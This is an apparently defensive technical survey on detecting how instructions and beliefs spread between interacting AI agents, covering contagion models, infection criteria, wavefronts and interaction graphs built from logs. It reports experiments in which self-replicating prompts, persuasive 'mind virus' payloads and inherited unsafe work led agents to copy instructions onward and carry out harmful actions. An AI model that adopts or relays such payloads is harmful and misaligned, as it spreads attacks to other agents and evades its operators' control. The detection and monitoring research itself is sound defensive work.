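# Detecting the spread of behaviours and payloads through networks of interacting AI agents

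## Interaction graphs, contagion and the wavefront

AI agents increasingly read what other AI agents write, so an instruction, belief or working habit that one agent takes up can pass to others. Detecting this spread means using records of which agent read what from which to establish whether something is passing between agents, which agents have it and where it is heading. The methods come mostly from network science and epidemiology, whose practitioners have worked for decades with contact records and incomplete case reports, but their use on AI agents is new. Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, gave an early demonstration of prompts that instruct each agent they reach to copy them onward. They simulated groups of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs. Where the prompt took hold, the number of infected agents rose almost exponentially at first, then levelled off as fewer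 uninfected agents remained. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, tested ideas that agents pass on by persuading one another, and judged them a "real but currently limited risk".

### Agents and the channels between them

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, and often with a memory, to carry out a task. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts on its surroundings with its tools, observes the result and starts again. The model does the planning, while ordinary software around it turns its output into actions and feeds the results back as text. The model's context is everything it has in view at one moment, which can include another agent's words. Two running copies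 of the same agent have separate contexts, so the study treats them as two agents. An investigator who counted products instead of running copies would miss one copy infecting another.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) distinguishes direct communication between agents from interaction through changes to a shared environment. Papadopoulos and colleagues included both in their coding experiment, in which six agents shared one sandbox. Five could send private messages, read and write files, and keep notes in a file named MEMORY.md. The sixth, which carried the idea from the start, could only send messages. Notes outlast an agent's context, so even after an operator wipes that context completely, the agent may read its own notes and carry on as before. On a message board, any number of agents may read a post, perhaps days later, without the writer having addressed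 them. Notes, files and posts are all artifacts, meaning stored objects that one agent writes and another may read later.

Reid and colleagues, who consulted companies in mid-2026, found that organisations rarely connect agents to each other on purpose, but that agents working for different employees may encounter each other through shared documents, calendars and codebases. A log of direct messages would not record these contacts.

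The payload is whatever spreads between agents, such as an instruction or a claim. It need not be an attack. Reid and colleagues list plain errors and wrong beliefs, as well as malicious instructions, among the things that propagate through networks of agents.

### The interaction graph

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. In an interaction graph, the nodes are agents, and an edge runs from each agent to every agent that has read something it wrote. The edge points towards the reader because influence can only travel that way. A graph with one-way edges is called directed. Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues (2014) note in their review, *Epidemic processes in complex networks*, that direction restricts the routes open to a contagion. A graph is weighted if each edge also carries a number. The simplest weight is the number of contacts, where a contact is one instance of an agent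 taking in something another agent wrote. If agents communicate through an artifact such as a file or a board, the artifact can also be a node, with an edge from the writer to the artifact and an edge from the artifact to each reader.

A network of six agents, A to F, is small enough to work through by hand. Over some period their logs show these numbers of messages read:

| Writer | Read by B | Read by C | Read by D | Read by E | Read by F |
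|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | – | – | – |
| B | – | 5 | 5 | – | – |
| C | – | – | 1 | 9 | – |
| D | – | – | – | – | 10 |
| E | – | – | – | – | 10 |

The spread starts at A, which has a path to each of the other five agents. A path is a chain of edges in which each edge begins where the previous one ended. If the spread had started at D, it could have reached only F, which has no outgoing edges. An agent's position in the network can matter as much as the content it sends. In experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, some ideas spread well when the infected agent could message every other agent directly. When it could message only one agent, which could then message the rest, those ideas mostly failed at the second hop.

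The table adds up the contacts but discards their order. Holme and Saramäki (2011), in *Temporal Networks*, keep the order by storing each contact as a triple $(i, j, t)$ of the two parties and the time. Something can travel along a path in this time-stamped graph only if the contacts on the path occur in time order. Such a path is called time-respecting. Suppose D read all five of B's messages in the morning, and B read nothing from A until the afternoon. The table still shows a path from A through B to D, but nothing from A can have reached D along it.

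Definitions of a time-respecting path differ on whether consecutive contacts can share a time stamp. Holme and Saramäki accept any sequence of contacts whose times do not decrease, whereas *Higher-Order Aggregate Networks in the Analysis of Temporal Networks* (2015) requires each link to occur strictly before the next. The difference matters when logs round time stamps to the minute and a fast pair of agents exchanges several messages within one minute.

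An investigator can compute two sets from time-respecting paths without assuming anything about probabilities. An agent's set of influence contains every agent it could have reached during the observed period, and its source set contains every agent that could have reached it. E's source set can include only A, B and C, whatever the times turn out to be.

Some processes also limit how long a carrier can hold a payload. Holme and Saramäki report a study of mobile-phone calls in which the share of people reachable rose sharply once each person could hold a message for about two days before passing it on. An agent whose operator clears its context every hour has about an hour to pass on a payload, unless it has written the payload to a memory file.

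### Models of contagion

A contagion model is a rule for how nodes change state. In the susceptible-infected (SI) model, each node is either susceptible or infected, and an infected node stays infected. According to *Critical phenomena in complex networks* (2007), this model has no threshold, so every node ends up infected, however slowly the contagion spreads. On a directed graph, that holds only for nodes reachable from the source. The susceptible-infected-recovered (SIR) model adds a third state for infected nodes that recover with lasting immunity, or drop out, and take no further part. An agent could enter this state by being shut down, or by being restarted from a clean copy with the payload blocked. An agent that its operator has only wiped may reread the file that carried the payload and be reinfected. Epidemiologists model this case with a variant in which recovered nodes become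 susceptible again.

The reproduction number R is the average number of other agents that one infected agent infects. Its starting value, $R_0$, applies while everyone else is still susceptible, as *On the Dynamics of Deterministic Epidemic Propagation over Networks* (2017) sets out. In a large, well-mixed population with infection rate $\beta$ and recovery rate $\mu$, Pastor-Satorras and colleagues derive

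$$\rho(t) \simeq \rho(0)\,e^{(\beta-\mu)t}, \qquad R_0 = \frac{\beta}{\mu},$$

where $\rho$ is the infected share and the approximation holds for the early phase. The turning point is 1. Take $\beta = 0.3$ and $\mu = 0.2$ per hour. Then $R_0$ is 1.5 and the number of infected agents doubles about every seven hours. If operators halve the time an agent stays infected, $\mu$ rises to 0.4, $R_0$ falls to 0.75 and the spread shrinks.

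That result assumes that individuals meet at random and that the population is large enough for chance to average out. Neither assumption suits a team of six agents. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues point out that an outbreak with $R_0$ above 1 can still die out by chance while few are infected.

*Source Detection in Complex Networks* (Zhan, Ke and colleagues, 2026) describes the independent-cascade model as diffusion through probabilistic activation attempts. In the model's usual form, a newly infected node gets one attempt on each neighbour, and each edge has its own chance of success. If every message from an infected agent has the same chance $p$ of infecting its reader, independently of the others, an edge with $n$ messages succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. If A sends eight messages to B and two to C, and $p = 0.2$ (an illustrative value), A infects B with probability 0.83 and C with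 probability 0.36, or 1.19 agents on average. All ten messages fail with probability $0.8^{10}$, about 0.11, in which case the spread ends with A. With $p = 0.1$ the average drops to 0.76, but A still infects at least one agent about 65 per cent of the time. In a group this small, a single outbreak is therefore weak evidence of whether the reproduction number is above or below 1.

By contrast, in the threshold model that *Topological data analysis of contagion maps for examining spreading processes on networks* (Taylor, Klimm and colleagues, 2014) adapts from Watts, a node adopts once the infected share of its neighbours exceeds a threshold $T$. An agent's relevant neighbours are those whose writing it reads. With $T = 0.4$ in the example network, B and C adopt at step 1, D and E at step 2, and F at step 3. With $T = 0.5$, C adopts only after B has joined A, so C adopts at step 2, D and E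 at step 3, and F at step 4. Under the original Watts rule, a share equal to the threshold is enough, so $T = 0.5$ would produce the same schedule as $T = 0.4$.

These models represent two kinds of contagion. In simple contagion, one exposure can be enough, even if further exposures make transmission more likely. Complex contagion needs reinforcement from several contacts. In the threshold model, the contacts must be with different neighbours, so ten messages from one infected agent count no more than one.

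The cascade and threshold models can differ on which agents are at risk. Suppose A and B are infected, C is clean, and D has read B's five messages. Under the cascade model with $p = 0.2$, D adopts with probability 0.67. Under the threshold model with $T = 0.5$, D stays clean until C is infected. Whether the cascade or the threshold model better fits language-model agents is an empirical question, and the answer may well vary with the language model and the payload.

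### The wavefront

At any given time, the wavefront is the set of contacts that lead from infected agents to agents not yet infected. If the agents of the example go on reading each other at the rates in the table, one possible course of the spread looks like this:

| Infected so far | Wavefront | Messages on it |
|---|---|---|
| A | A→B, A→C | 10 |
| A, B | A→C, B→C, B→D | 12 |
| A, B, C | B→D, C→D, C→E | 15 |
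| A, B, C, E | B→D, C→D, E→F | 16 |
| A, B, C, D, E | D→F, E→F | 20 |

The edge from A to B leaves the wavefront as soon as B is infected, even if A keeps sending B messages. A message that B wrote before it took up the payload cannot carry the payload to D, even if D reads it after B is infected, so an accurate wavefront requires knowing when each message was written as well as when it was read.

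The term "wavefront" comes from network epidemiology, where it first described geographic spread. Taylor and colleagues use "wavefront propagation" for the outward growth of an infected cluster's boundary, as in the Black Death. They contrast it with the appearance of new clusters, which occurs when a long-range link such as an air route carries the contagion to an uninfected area. Mahler, Tillmann and Porter (2018), in *Analysis of contagion maps on a class of networks*, make the same distinction between local edges, which follow the underlying space, and long-range edges, which do not. In the threshold model, the balance between the two kinds of spread depends on the threshold $T$. When $T$ is low, new clusters appear often and the contagion spreads quickly. When $T$ is moderate, it spreads slowly along local edges, and when $T$ is high, it does not spread.

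Air travel carries epidemics between distant places, so their spread looks irregular on a map. Epidemiologists recovered a regular front by measuring distance along traffic flows. *Effective Distances for Epidemics Spreading on Complex Networks* (Iannelli, Koher and colleagues, 2016) describes how an epidemic measured this way looks like a circular wave moving out from its source. Agents have no geographic map, but a message board that joins two otherwise separate teams probably acts like an air route. A front that seems to jump between agents may only have passed through an artifact that nobody logged.

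In published work on agent security so far, researchers have mostly classified agents as infected or not and have seldom tracked the wavefront. Papadopoulos and colleagues scored each agent's final memory file to decide whether it was infected, and Lee and Tiwari counted infected agents turn by turn. Both are sensible measures of how far something spread, but an operator in the middle of an outbreak also needs to know which contacts to cut.

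### The questions a detector must answer

Suppose an operator of the six agents finds an odd instruction in E's memory file. The operator first has to determine whether the instruction is spreading, since E may have come up with it alone, or two agents may have read it on the same web page without influencing each other. If it is spreading, the operator has to find out which agents have it, applying the same criterion for infection to every agent. Which agents could be infected next depends on the wavefront. If E is infected, F is exposed through the ten messages it read from E, whatever D's state.

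The first case somebody notices need not be the source of the spread, as Zhan and colleagues stress, and here it is not. They add that if nodes can recover, a search among currently infected nodes can miss the source. If somebody restarted A from a clean copy last night, for example, such a search would miss it this morning.

Finally, these answers are uncertain because the operator can inspect only the network of contacts that the logs recorded. This differs from both the network of contacts that took place and the network of contacts that transmitted the payload. If the logs lack the seven messages that C read from A and B, C appears to have no agent upstream of it, and every path to E appears to begin at C.

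## Deciding who counts as exposed and who as infected

The operator who found an odd instruction in E's memory file now has to check the other five agents. Suppose the instruction began with A, and a search of every log and file gives these results:

| Agent | Read it | Stored it | Acted on it | Passed it on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | source | word for word | yes | yes |
| B | yes | word for word | no | yes |
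| C | yes | no | no | yes |
| D | yes | quoted in a warning | no | only in the warning |
| E | yes | in its own words | yes | no |
| F | yes, in D's warning | no | no | no |

A search of stored files for the exact text finds A, B and D. A search for notes that endorse the instruction in any wording finds A, B and E. Only A and E acted on it. At the message rates given earlier, the wavefront contains 17 messages by the exact-text count, 22 by the endorsement count and 20 by the action count, and it involves different contacts each time. The endorsement count also shows no infected agent upstream of E, because E reads only C and C stored nothing. An operator who relied on that count might conclude that E had come up with the instruction on its own.

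The infected share, the reproduction number, the wavefront and the apparent source all depend on the criterion for infection. An investigator should fix that criterion before counting, because choosing it afterwards makes it possible to make the outbreak look large or small. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) uses about the loosest criterion possible. In its simulations, an agent is infected as soon as an extremist narrative reaches it, and repeated contact adds to its exposure. That may suit a model of how much each agent hears, but here it would count all six agents as infected, including D, which tried to stop the spread. It is better to call an agent "exposed" if it has taken in the payload, and "infected" only if it also meets a fixed criterion of adoption.

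### What each marker misses and wrongly catches

Exact text is the easiest marker to check. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) used it under ideal conditions, marking each agent as infected or not in every round. Its marker was a randomly generated codeword unrelated to the agents' task, which an agent was unlikely to produce by chance. Before matching, the software standardised characters and line endings and removed invisible characters, since any of these can make identical-looking copies differ. An operator in a real outbreak has no planted codeword and must search for phrases from the payload. That search misses agents that reworded the payload and flags agents that quote it in order to reject it. In one experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues, one agent talked another out of its infection. The recovered agent then wrote itself a note that named the payload and listed its techniques, and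 a phrase search could easily have flagged that note.

A language model that judges text against a written rubric can recognise a paraphrase, but it may also flag agents that merely discuss the same subject. Even a good judge produces many false positives when infection is rare. Suppose it recognises 90 per cent of infected agents and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones. Among 500 agents of which 10 are infected, it flags 9 infected agents and about 25 clean ones, so a person has to read the flagged agents' files to tell them apart.

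An entry in persistent memory shows that the payload can survive a context wipe. This marker misses agents that hold the payload only in their context, and agents that keep poor notes. In one of the coding-team tests, DeepSeek V3.2 did not write to memory, which Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute mainly to limited capability. The marker also picks up entries that the agent will never act on.

An observable action, such as running a command or creating a file, is the strongest evidence of infection if the record is outside the agent's control. But if infection is judged by actions alone, B would count as clean because it passed the instruction on without acting on it, and an agent that took the same action for unrelated reasons would count as infected.

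### Dating an infection

In another outbreak on the same network, B reads an instruction from A at 10:05, stores it at 10:20, forwards it to D at 10:40 and acts on it at 13:00, during the first task that allows it. D reads B's message at 10:45, stores the instruction at 10:50 and acts on it at 11:30. Dating infections by storage correctly places B's before D's. If an investigator dated them by action instead, D's would come first, and the investigator would rule out the contact that infected D.

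Logs seldom show to the minute when an agent was infected. If an operator copies the memory files every night, the infection happened between the last clean copy and the first infected one, and recording both times is safer than picking a date between them. If the marker appears before any recorded exposure, either the logs are missing a contact or the agent got the payload some other way.

Dates also affect later calculations. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) computes the generation interval, the time between an agent's infection and each infection it causes. If an investigator dated the infecting agent by storage and its recipient by action, the interval would include however long the recipient waited to act. Investigators therefore need separate time-stamped entries for exposure, storage, action and retransmission, so that they can apply one criterion to every agent and later test another.

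### The criteria in the "Mind Viruses" experiments

Papadopoulos and colleagues used different criteria in their two settings. In the coding team, each agent ran for 30 turns, after which a system message warned the clean agents that their context was about to be wiped and gave them one last turn to write to memory. A language-model judge then scored each final memory file from 0 to 3, and an agent counted as infected only if its file scored 3. The researchers had also tried judging the whole transcript and questioning the agents afterwards, but found the results noisy.

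The rubrics were strict. For a payload about whale welfare, an agent that only retold the story it had heard scored 1. To score 3, it had to go further, for example by proposing its own measures to protect whales. This avoids counting agents that merely mention whales as infected, but it also counts a relay such as C as uninfected, so the scores are better for studying persuasion than for tracing how a payload spread. The rubrics also differed between ideologies, which makes comparisons between their infection rates less reliable.

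In the other setting, the agent chain, agents met in pairs. Each had its own sandbox and ten turns in which to exchange messages. The system then wiped its context, so a payload could survive only in files. One of these, the soul file, held the agent's standing instructions, and the software inserted it into the agent's prompt at every start. An agent counted as infected by a payload that called for an action if its files reflected the content and would probably lead it to spread the payload when it next woke. For each hop the researchers ran a fixed number of conversations, shared evenly among the agents infected at the previous hop. For these action payloads, the outcome depended heavily on where the spreading agent had stored the payload:

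| Spreading agent | Share of infected agents | Passed it on | Failed because of the spreader | Failed because of the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | – | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Payload in soul file | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Payload in other files | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Agents that had the payload in an ordinary file often overlooked or dismissed it when they woke. A memory marker that doesn't distinguish between file types would group together agents whose rates of passing on the payload differ threefold.

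From such rates the researchers derive a rough rule, that a payload tends to spread exponentially if agents meet more than $1/p$ others, where $p$ is the chance of infection per meeting. The reasoning is short. An infected agent that meets $m$ clean agents infects $mp$ of them on average, so

$$R = mp > 1 \quad\text{when}\quad m > \frac{1}{p}.$$

The turning point is 1.8 meetings at 55 per cent and 5.9 at 17 per cent. The rule assumes that $p$ stays about the same from hop to hop and that each meeting is with an uninfected agent.

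The measured $p$ also depends on the infection criterion. If the true $p$ is 0.5 but the marker misses half of the newly infected agents, the measured $p$ is 0.25. The turning point then appears to be four meetings instead of two, and an operator might wrongly think the network is safe.

### How the payload changes as it spreads

A marker of infection that works at the first hop may fail at later ones. When Papadopoulos and colleagues ran ideological payloads through ten hops, they let an agent continue the chain if its files held anything likely to be passed on, and they tested for the original belief with separate questions. For some payloads, the infection rate held steady while the belief faded. A payload that advocated rights for AI systems lost its stance on rights and kept only the idea of a chain of minds. One about American dominance turned into a remark on the type of computer the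 agents ran on. The payloads changed partly because agents retold them in their own words and partly because they merged with the soul file's default text. At the last hop, these outbreaks were still active if infection means holding something likely to be passed on, but had largely ended if it means holding the original belief.

Payloads that called for an action changed less, because agents mostly copied them whole. The researchers followed four of them for 20 hops. They ran 20 conversations per hop and wiped every file except the soul file in between. They measured similarity as the share of a copy's 6-grams (runs of six consecutive units of text) that also occurred in the original. All four payloads reached the last hop. Two drifted steadily from the original wording, and the copies of one of these split into a group that stayed fairly close to it and a group that had diverged completely.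 Altered copies of the other two appeared but soon died out.

Some altered versions infected more agents than the original did in a single-hop comparison, so exact-text matching may miss the copies that spread best. An investigator can add new wording from confirmed cases, but must then search all the agents again, including those already cleared. Otherwise later agents are checked for more wordings than earlier ones, and the outbreak can seem to grow only because the marker has changed. Alterations can also help an investigator. One surviving version had acquired a growing list of the agents that had carried it, which an investigator could check against the contact logs.

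### Differences between models, a warning, and Moltbook

How often exposure leads to infection varies by model. In the coding team, a payload about AI supremacy infected agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but none running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. With the action payloads in the chain, GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, while Sonnet 4.6 was immune and Gemini 3.1 Pro very resistant. Papadopoulos and colleagues had tuned their payloads on Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, so low rates in other models may partly reflect payloads poorly suited to them. To estimate infections from exposures, an operator needs at least to log which model each agent runs on.

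A one-paragraph warning in the soul file, which told agents that self-spreading ideas existed and not to comply with them, stopped the action payloads completely. The researchers then tried more than 150 new payloads against Claude Haiku 4.5 agents with this warning, and none spread beyond one hop. In rare cases, a warned agent carried out the requested action but refused to pass the payload on. A marker based on actions would count that agent as infected, even though it had ended the chain.

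The same team searched for spread outside the laboratory, on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They narrowed 1.4 million posts dated up to 18 March 2026 to about 2,000 apparent attempts at spread by some 400 authors, then used text matching to find related posts. In nearly every cluster, one or a few accounts wrote most of the posts. The most prominent attempt asked agents to post in a particular forum and repeat the request. Seven accounts that posted in sync produced most of the traffic, and when they stopped, the other agents soon stopped too, so the request had travelled one hop at most. The only exception was Crustafarianism, a mock religion, where activity continued briefly after the main account slowed down, though human operators may have caused some of it.

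The researchers conclude that probably no payload spread successfully on Moltbook. That seems fair for spread through public posts, but posts show only retransmission. An agent that stored a payload and acted on it without posting would not appear in the data.

### Exposure and adoption measured separately

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes exposed agents from infected ones in its model. An exposed agent has received unsafe material from another agent, and an infected agent has produced or carried out a harmful continuation. In this model, an agent can also become infected without exposure, by starting the unsafe behaviour itself.

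The study tested adoption in 20 scenarios. In the exposure condition, an agent inherited another agent's unfinished and unsafe work with the message "Continue". A protected log counted only the harmful actions that the recipient itself then carried out.

| Model | Normal task | Direct harmful request | After exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
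| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Good behaviour on normal tasks is therefore weak evidence of what an agent will do once exposed, which is a reason to check exposed agents before they act. The baseline is rough, however, because each scenario ran only once per condition. Wu and colleagues calculate that finding no harm in 20 runs is compatible with a true harm rate of up to 13.9 per cent. The unsafe work was also synthetic, and messages that agents exchange naturally may have a different effect.

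An agent that did no harm had not necessarily recovered either. When DeepSeek V4 Flash inherited only part of the unsafe work, it did no harm in any of its 60 runs, but it also completed none of the tasks safely, timing out in 22 runs and leaving the other 38 unresolved. An operator should mark such an agent as undetermined, because it may still carry the payload. The experiment did not measure transmission beyond the recipient, so its percentages are not estimates of the reproduction number.

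### Whether one contact is enough

An exposure record also needs to show how many different infected agents an agent has read. Feng, Hitz and colleagues (2025), in *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, repeated two choice experiments with agents running on five language models. Each agent played the part of a human participant and chose between energy policies or messaging apps, knowing what percentage of its peers had already adopted each option. The researchers defined the adoption threshold as

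$$\tau = \frac{U_0 - U_A}{\gamma},$$

where $U_0$ is the value of keeping the status quo, $U_A$ the value of the option's own features and $\gamma$ the weight given to peers. Average thresholds were lower for the agents than for the humans in both experiments. In simulations on school friendship networks, replacing 20 per cent of the humans with GPT-3.5 agents multiplied adoption by 1.14 for the policies and by 2.22 for the apps.

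Complex contagion can look like simple contagion when thresholds are low. An agent with a threshold of 0.25 that reads four others adopts after one of them does, while the same agent on a board with 20 writers needs five. A detector that requires several infected contacts would therefore miss the adoption in the small team. The evidence is indirect, because it comes from survey answers by agents in assigned roles, and the method assumes a threshold rather than testing for one.

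Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) tested this more directly in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*. They told an agent how many of its ten peers had accepted a claim, such as a forecast of tomorrow's temperature, and measured the probability that it would accept the claim too. As endorsements increased, the probability followed an S-shaped curve, low at first and then rising steeply. For a plausible claim, it reached 50 per cent with three endorsements from experts or about nine from unreliable peers. In groups of 30, the claim reached an average of 67 per cent of agents on clustered networks, where an agent's contacts tend also to be in contact with each other, and 43 per cent on random networks with the same number of links. Reinforcement explains the difference, since agents in a cluster hear the same claim from several contacts. For such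 a payload, an operator should watch close-knit teams at least as carefully as the links between teams.

The models were small and gave one-word answers, and the clustering result applies to claims near the tipping point between spreading and failing. But in the agent chain of Papadopoulos and colleagues, one partner was often enough, although that partner could send several messages. Which pattern applies probably depends on the payload.

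An operator with enough cases can check this by plotting the share of agents infected against the number of distinct infected agents whose messages they had read. If each source independently has a 20 per cent chance of infecting the reader, the shares for one to four sources are 20, 36, 49 and 59 per cent, so each further source adds less than the one before. If the second or third source adds more than the first, reinforcement is the more likely explanation. The comparison should be between agents that read similar numbers of messages, because agents with more infected sources will usually have read more infected messages too.

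Banerjee and Moghaddas also found that a claim was much harder to remove than to establish. They added agents that never abandoned the claim, continuing until the whole group believed it. When they then removed those agents, the group still believed the claim. Shutting down the source of such a belief would not by itself remove it from the other agents, so the operator would have to re-examine each of them.

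## Building the interaction graph from logs

The six-agent examples assumed that the operator knew who had read what. In practice, the operator has to work this out from logs that engineers mostly keep for debugging or compliance, and a careless step can add false contacts or drop real ones. The operator first collects the records, then decides which entries belong to the same agent and adds an edge for each read. Finally, the operator uses time stamps and file versions to rule out paths that no behaviour or payload could have taken.

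### Collecting the records

*Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) builds its graphs from four kinds of record that agent platforms commonly keep: planning and reasoning traces, tool calls, messages between agents, and system events such as retries and timeouts. Messages and tool calls matter most for tracing spread because they show what entered an agent's context. An operator should also log every read and write of memory, which *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts as part of a trace. Without those entries, if an agent picks up a payload from its own old notes, the infection will seem to have no source.

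Sometimes the operator cannot see inside an agent, for instance because another company runs it. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) recorded tool calls at a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway captured each call's input, output and place in the sequence without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning.

A tool-call log can still miss reads, because a single shell command may open files that the log does not list. *AgentSpy* (2026) compares an agent's own log with system-level records of the commands it ran, the files it opened and the hosts it contacted. When one agent ran a script for searching Google Scholar, its log held only the command and an error message, but the system records showed that the script had read its own file and contacted no host. Such records would also show whether a script had opened another agent's notes.

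In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) turned the tool logs of 1,902 runs by AI coding teams into graphs. In ten runs, the graph lacked the write that produced the finished program because an agent had created the file through the shell. These missing writes can be detected because the finished file has no recorded writer. Shell reads leave no such trace, so the number of missing reads is unknown and may be much larger.

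The records are also reliable only if they are protected from tampering. Zhang and colleagues assume that no agent can forge its identity or alter the logs, but Wang and colleagues found that few of the systems they surveyed reported any safeguard that would reveal tampering. The operator should at least store the logs where the agents cannot modify them.

### Deciding what counts as one agent

Logs identify agents by account, display name, session or process, and these identifiers do not always match. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and its released interaction graphs identify agents by display name alone. An agent that changed its name would therefore appear as two nodes, and two agents with the same name would be merged into one. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), which also used Moltbook data, had to exclude an author called "unknown"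 because it was a placeholder that would have become a false hub linking unrelated agents.

Agents that restart are harder to represent. Suppose an agent starts each morning with an empty context and the previous day's memory file. It is safer to make each session a node and the memory file another, with a write edge from Monday's session to the file and a read edge from the file to Tuesday's session. Treating all the sessions as one node would hide the file's role in carrying a payload from Monday to Tuesday, while leaving the sessions unlinked would show no source for Tuesday's infection. Separate session nodes linked through the file also correctly show two sessions that run at once and share it as two agents that can infect each other. The operator can merge an agent's sessions later to report totals.

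### Adding an edge for each read

A message that nobody opened cannot have influenced anyone. In the teams that Destefanis and Aste studied, agents sent messages with one tool and collected them with another, so contact occurs when an agent collects a message. The log should also record when each message was written. *DIG to Heal* (2026) stores both when each event was generated and when each recipient received it.

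Public data often record who replied to whom instead of who read what. The Moltbook graph in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) has an edge from each commenter to the agent it replied to, so anything that spread would have travelled in the opposite direction to the edges. Suppose X writes a post, Y comments on it and Z replies to Y. The data released with *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* include two graphs that would each miss part of this thread. One links Y and Z to X, the post's author, but not to each other, although Y could have infected Z. The other records only replies to comments, so it links Z to Y but links neither of them to X, although X could have infected Y through the post, and Z probably saw the post too. Neither graph includes agents that only read.

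People can belong in the graph as well. *Beyond Preset Identities* (2026) reconstructs a network from 791 chat entries, keeping the 635 non-empty messages among ten agents and excluding 155 that involve the researcher. This exclusion is reasonable for studying how agents relate to one another, but in a study of contagion it would break any path on which a person passed something from one agent to another.

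### Giving boards and files their own nodes

Suppose 50 agents all read and write one message board. If the graph contains only agents, each needs an edge to each of the other 49, which makes $50 \times 49 = 2{,}450$ edges. If the board is also a node, each agent needs only one edge for writing and one for reading, which makes 100. Adding another agent adds 100 edges to the agent-only graph and two to the graph with the board.

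The larger graph is also wrong, because it shows every agent as having read every other agent. If the agents take turns, each reading the board once and then posting once, an agent can influence only those that come after it. Half of the edges, 1,225, then represent contacts that cannot have happened. A graph with the board as a node avoids this error if its edges record the times of the writes and reads.

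A bipartite graph has two types of node, and every edge joins one type to the other. *Let There Be Claws* represents Moltbook this way, with 12,039 edges joining 10,191 agents to 759 forums. It also derives a graph of agents alone, in which two agents are neighbours if they posted in the same forum. This second graph suits questions about shared interests but is a poor guide to spread. A forum with 1,000 posters would contribute 499,500 pairs of neighbours, many of whom may never have read each other's posts.

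A single node for a whole board can be too coarse. If an agent loads only the latest 20 posts, the graph would still count it as exposed to the earlier ones. If the logs show which posts each read returned, every post should be a node. The same applies to messages broadcast to a whole team. In teams of 16 that could choose how to communicate, Destefanis and Aste found that 12 of 20 runs used broadcasts and no messages to named agents.

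Their experiments also show how much traffic can move into files. When teams of eight had to coordinate through files, direct messages fell from 134 to 26 per run in one version of the task.

### Versions and time order

Files change, so the graph must record which version each agent read. Suppose the logs contain these events:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | A creates plan.md, version 1 |
| 09:10 | B reads version 1 |
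| 09:20 | C edits the file, producing version 2 |
| 09:30 | D reads version 2 |
| 09:40 | B writes summary.md |
| 09:50 | F reads summary.md |

If the graph has a single node for plan.md and no times on its edges, both A and C appear able to reach B, D and F. If each version of the file has its own node, C's edit leads only to D, because B read the file ten minutes before C changed it. A can still reach D if version 2 keeps A's text, so version 1 needs an edge to version 2 unless C replaced everything. *Share-Borne AI Virus* uses a node for each version. Its read edges start at the version an agent read, and its write edges end at the version the agent produced.

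An investigator can also exclude paths that run backward in time by giving every action its own node, as *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (2026) does. In that paper's graph, every edge must lead to a later point in logical time, which is the order of events regardless of clock readings. B's actions at 09:10 and 09:40 become separate nodes, and an edge from the first to the second represents what B remembers. If the operator wiped B's context at 09:25 and B had saved no notes, the investigator removes that edge, which also removes the path from A through B to F.

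Clocks on different machines often disagree, so timestamps can put events in the wrong order. The error is obvious when a message appears to arrive before it was written, but smaller discrepancies may go unnoticed. Numbering events as they occur is more reliable, and *Share-Borne AI Virus* does this for events within the same time step. The logs from *Beyond Preset Identities* record the order of the rounds but not the order of exposures within a round. With logs like these, an investigator can build the graph twice, once allowing paths within a round and once forbidding them, and rely only on conclusions that hold in both.

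### The intended graph and the observed one

Designers of multi-agent systems usually have a graph showing which agents are supposed to communicate with which others. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares this graph with what happens. Its software uses the system's configuration to derive a static graph of all permitted paths, then builds a dynamic graph as the agents work. The nodes are agents and tools. An agent's node holds its system prompt, role and declared capabilities, while a tool's node holds constraints on its inputs and outputs. The edges are messages and tool calls, each with a time stamp and its content. Microsoft's Magentic-One, one of the two systems in the case studies, has a ledger shared by all its agents, which the graph represents as a memory node. The software collects traces with OpenTelemetry, a standard for recording what software does, and Phoenix,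 a monitoring platform.

An edge that appears in the dynamic graph but not in the static one deserves investigation. But a payload can travel entirely along permitted edges. In the other case study, of an email assistant, the attack paths overlapped with a normal one, so the software also had to examine the content of messages and calls.

*AgentGraph* (Wu, Cho and colleagues) uses six types of node: agents, tasks, tools, inputs, outputs and humans. Its edge types include "consumed by", from an input to the agent that takes it in; "uses", from an agent to a tool; "produces", from a task to its output; and "delivers to", from an output to a human. Others show who performs a task and which task comes next. The scheme describes a single workflow well, but it has no separate node type for a shared file. To follow a payload from one agent to another, an investigator would have to recognise that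 the first agent's output was the second agent's input and join the two nodes.

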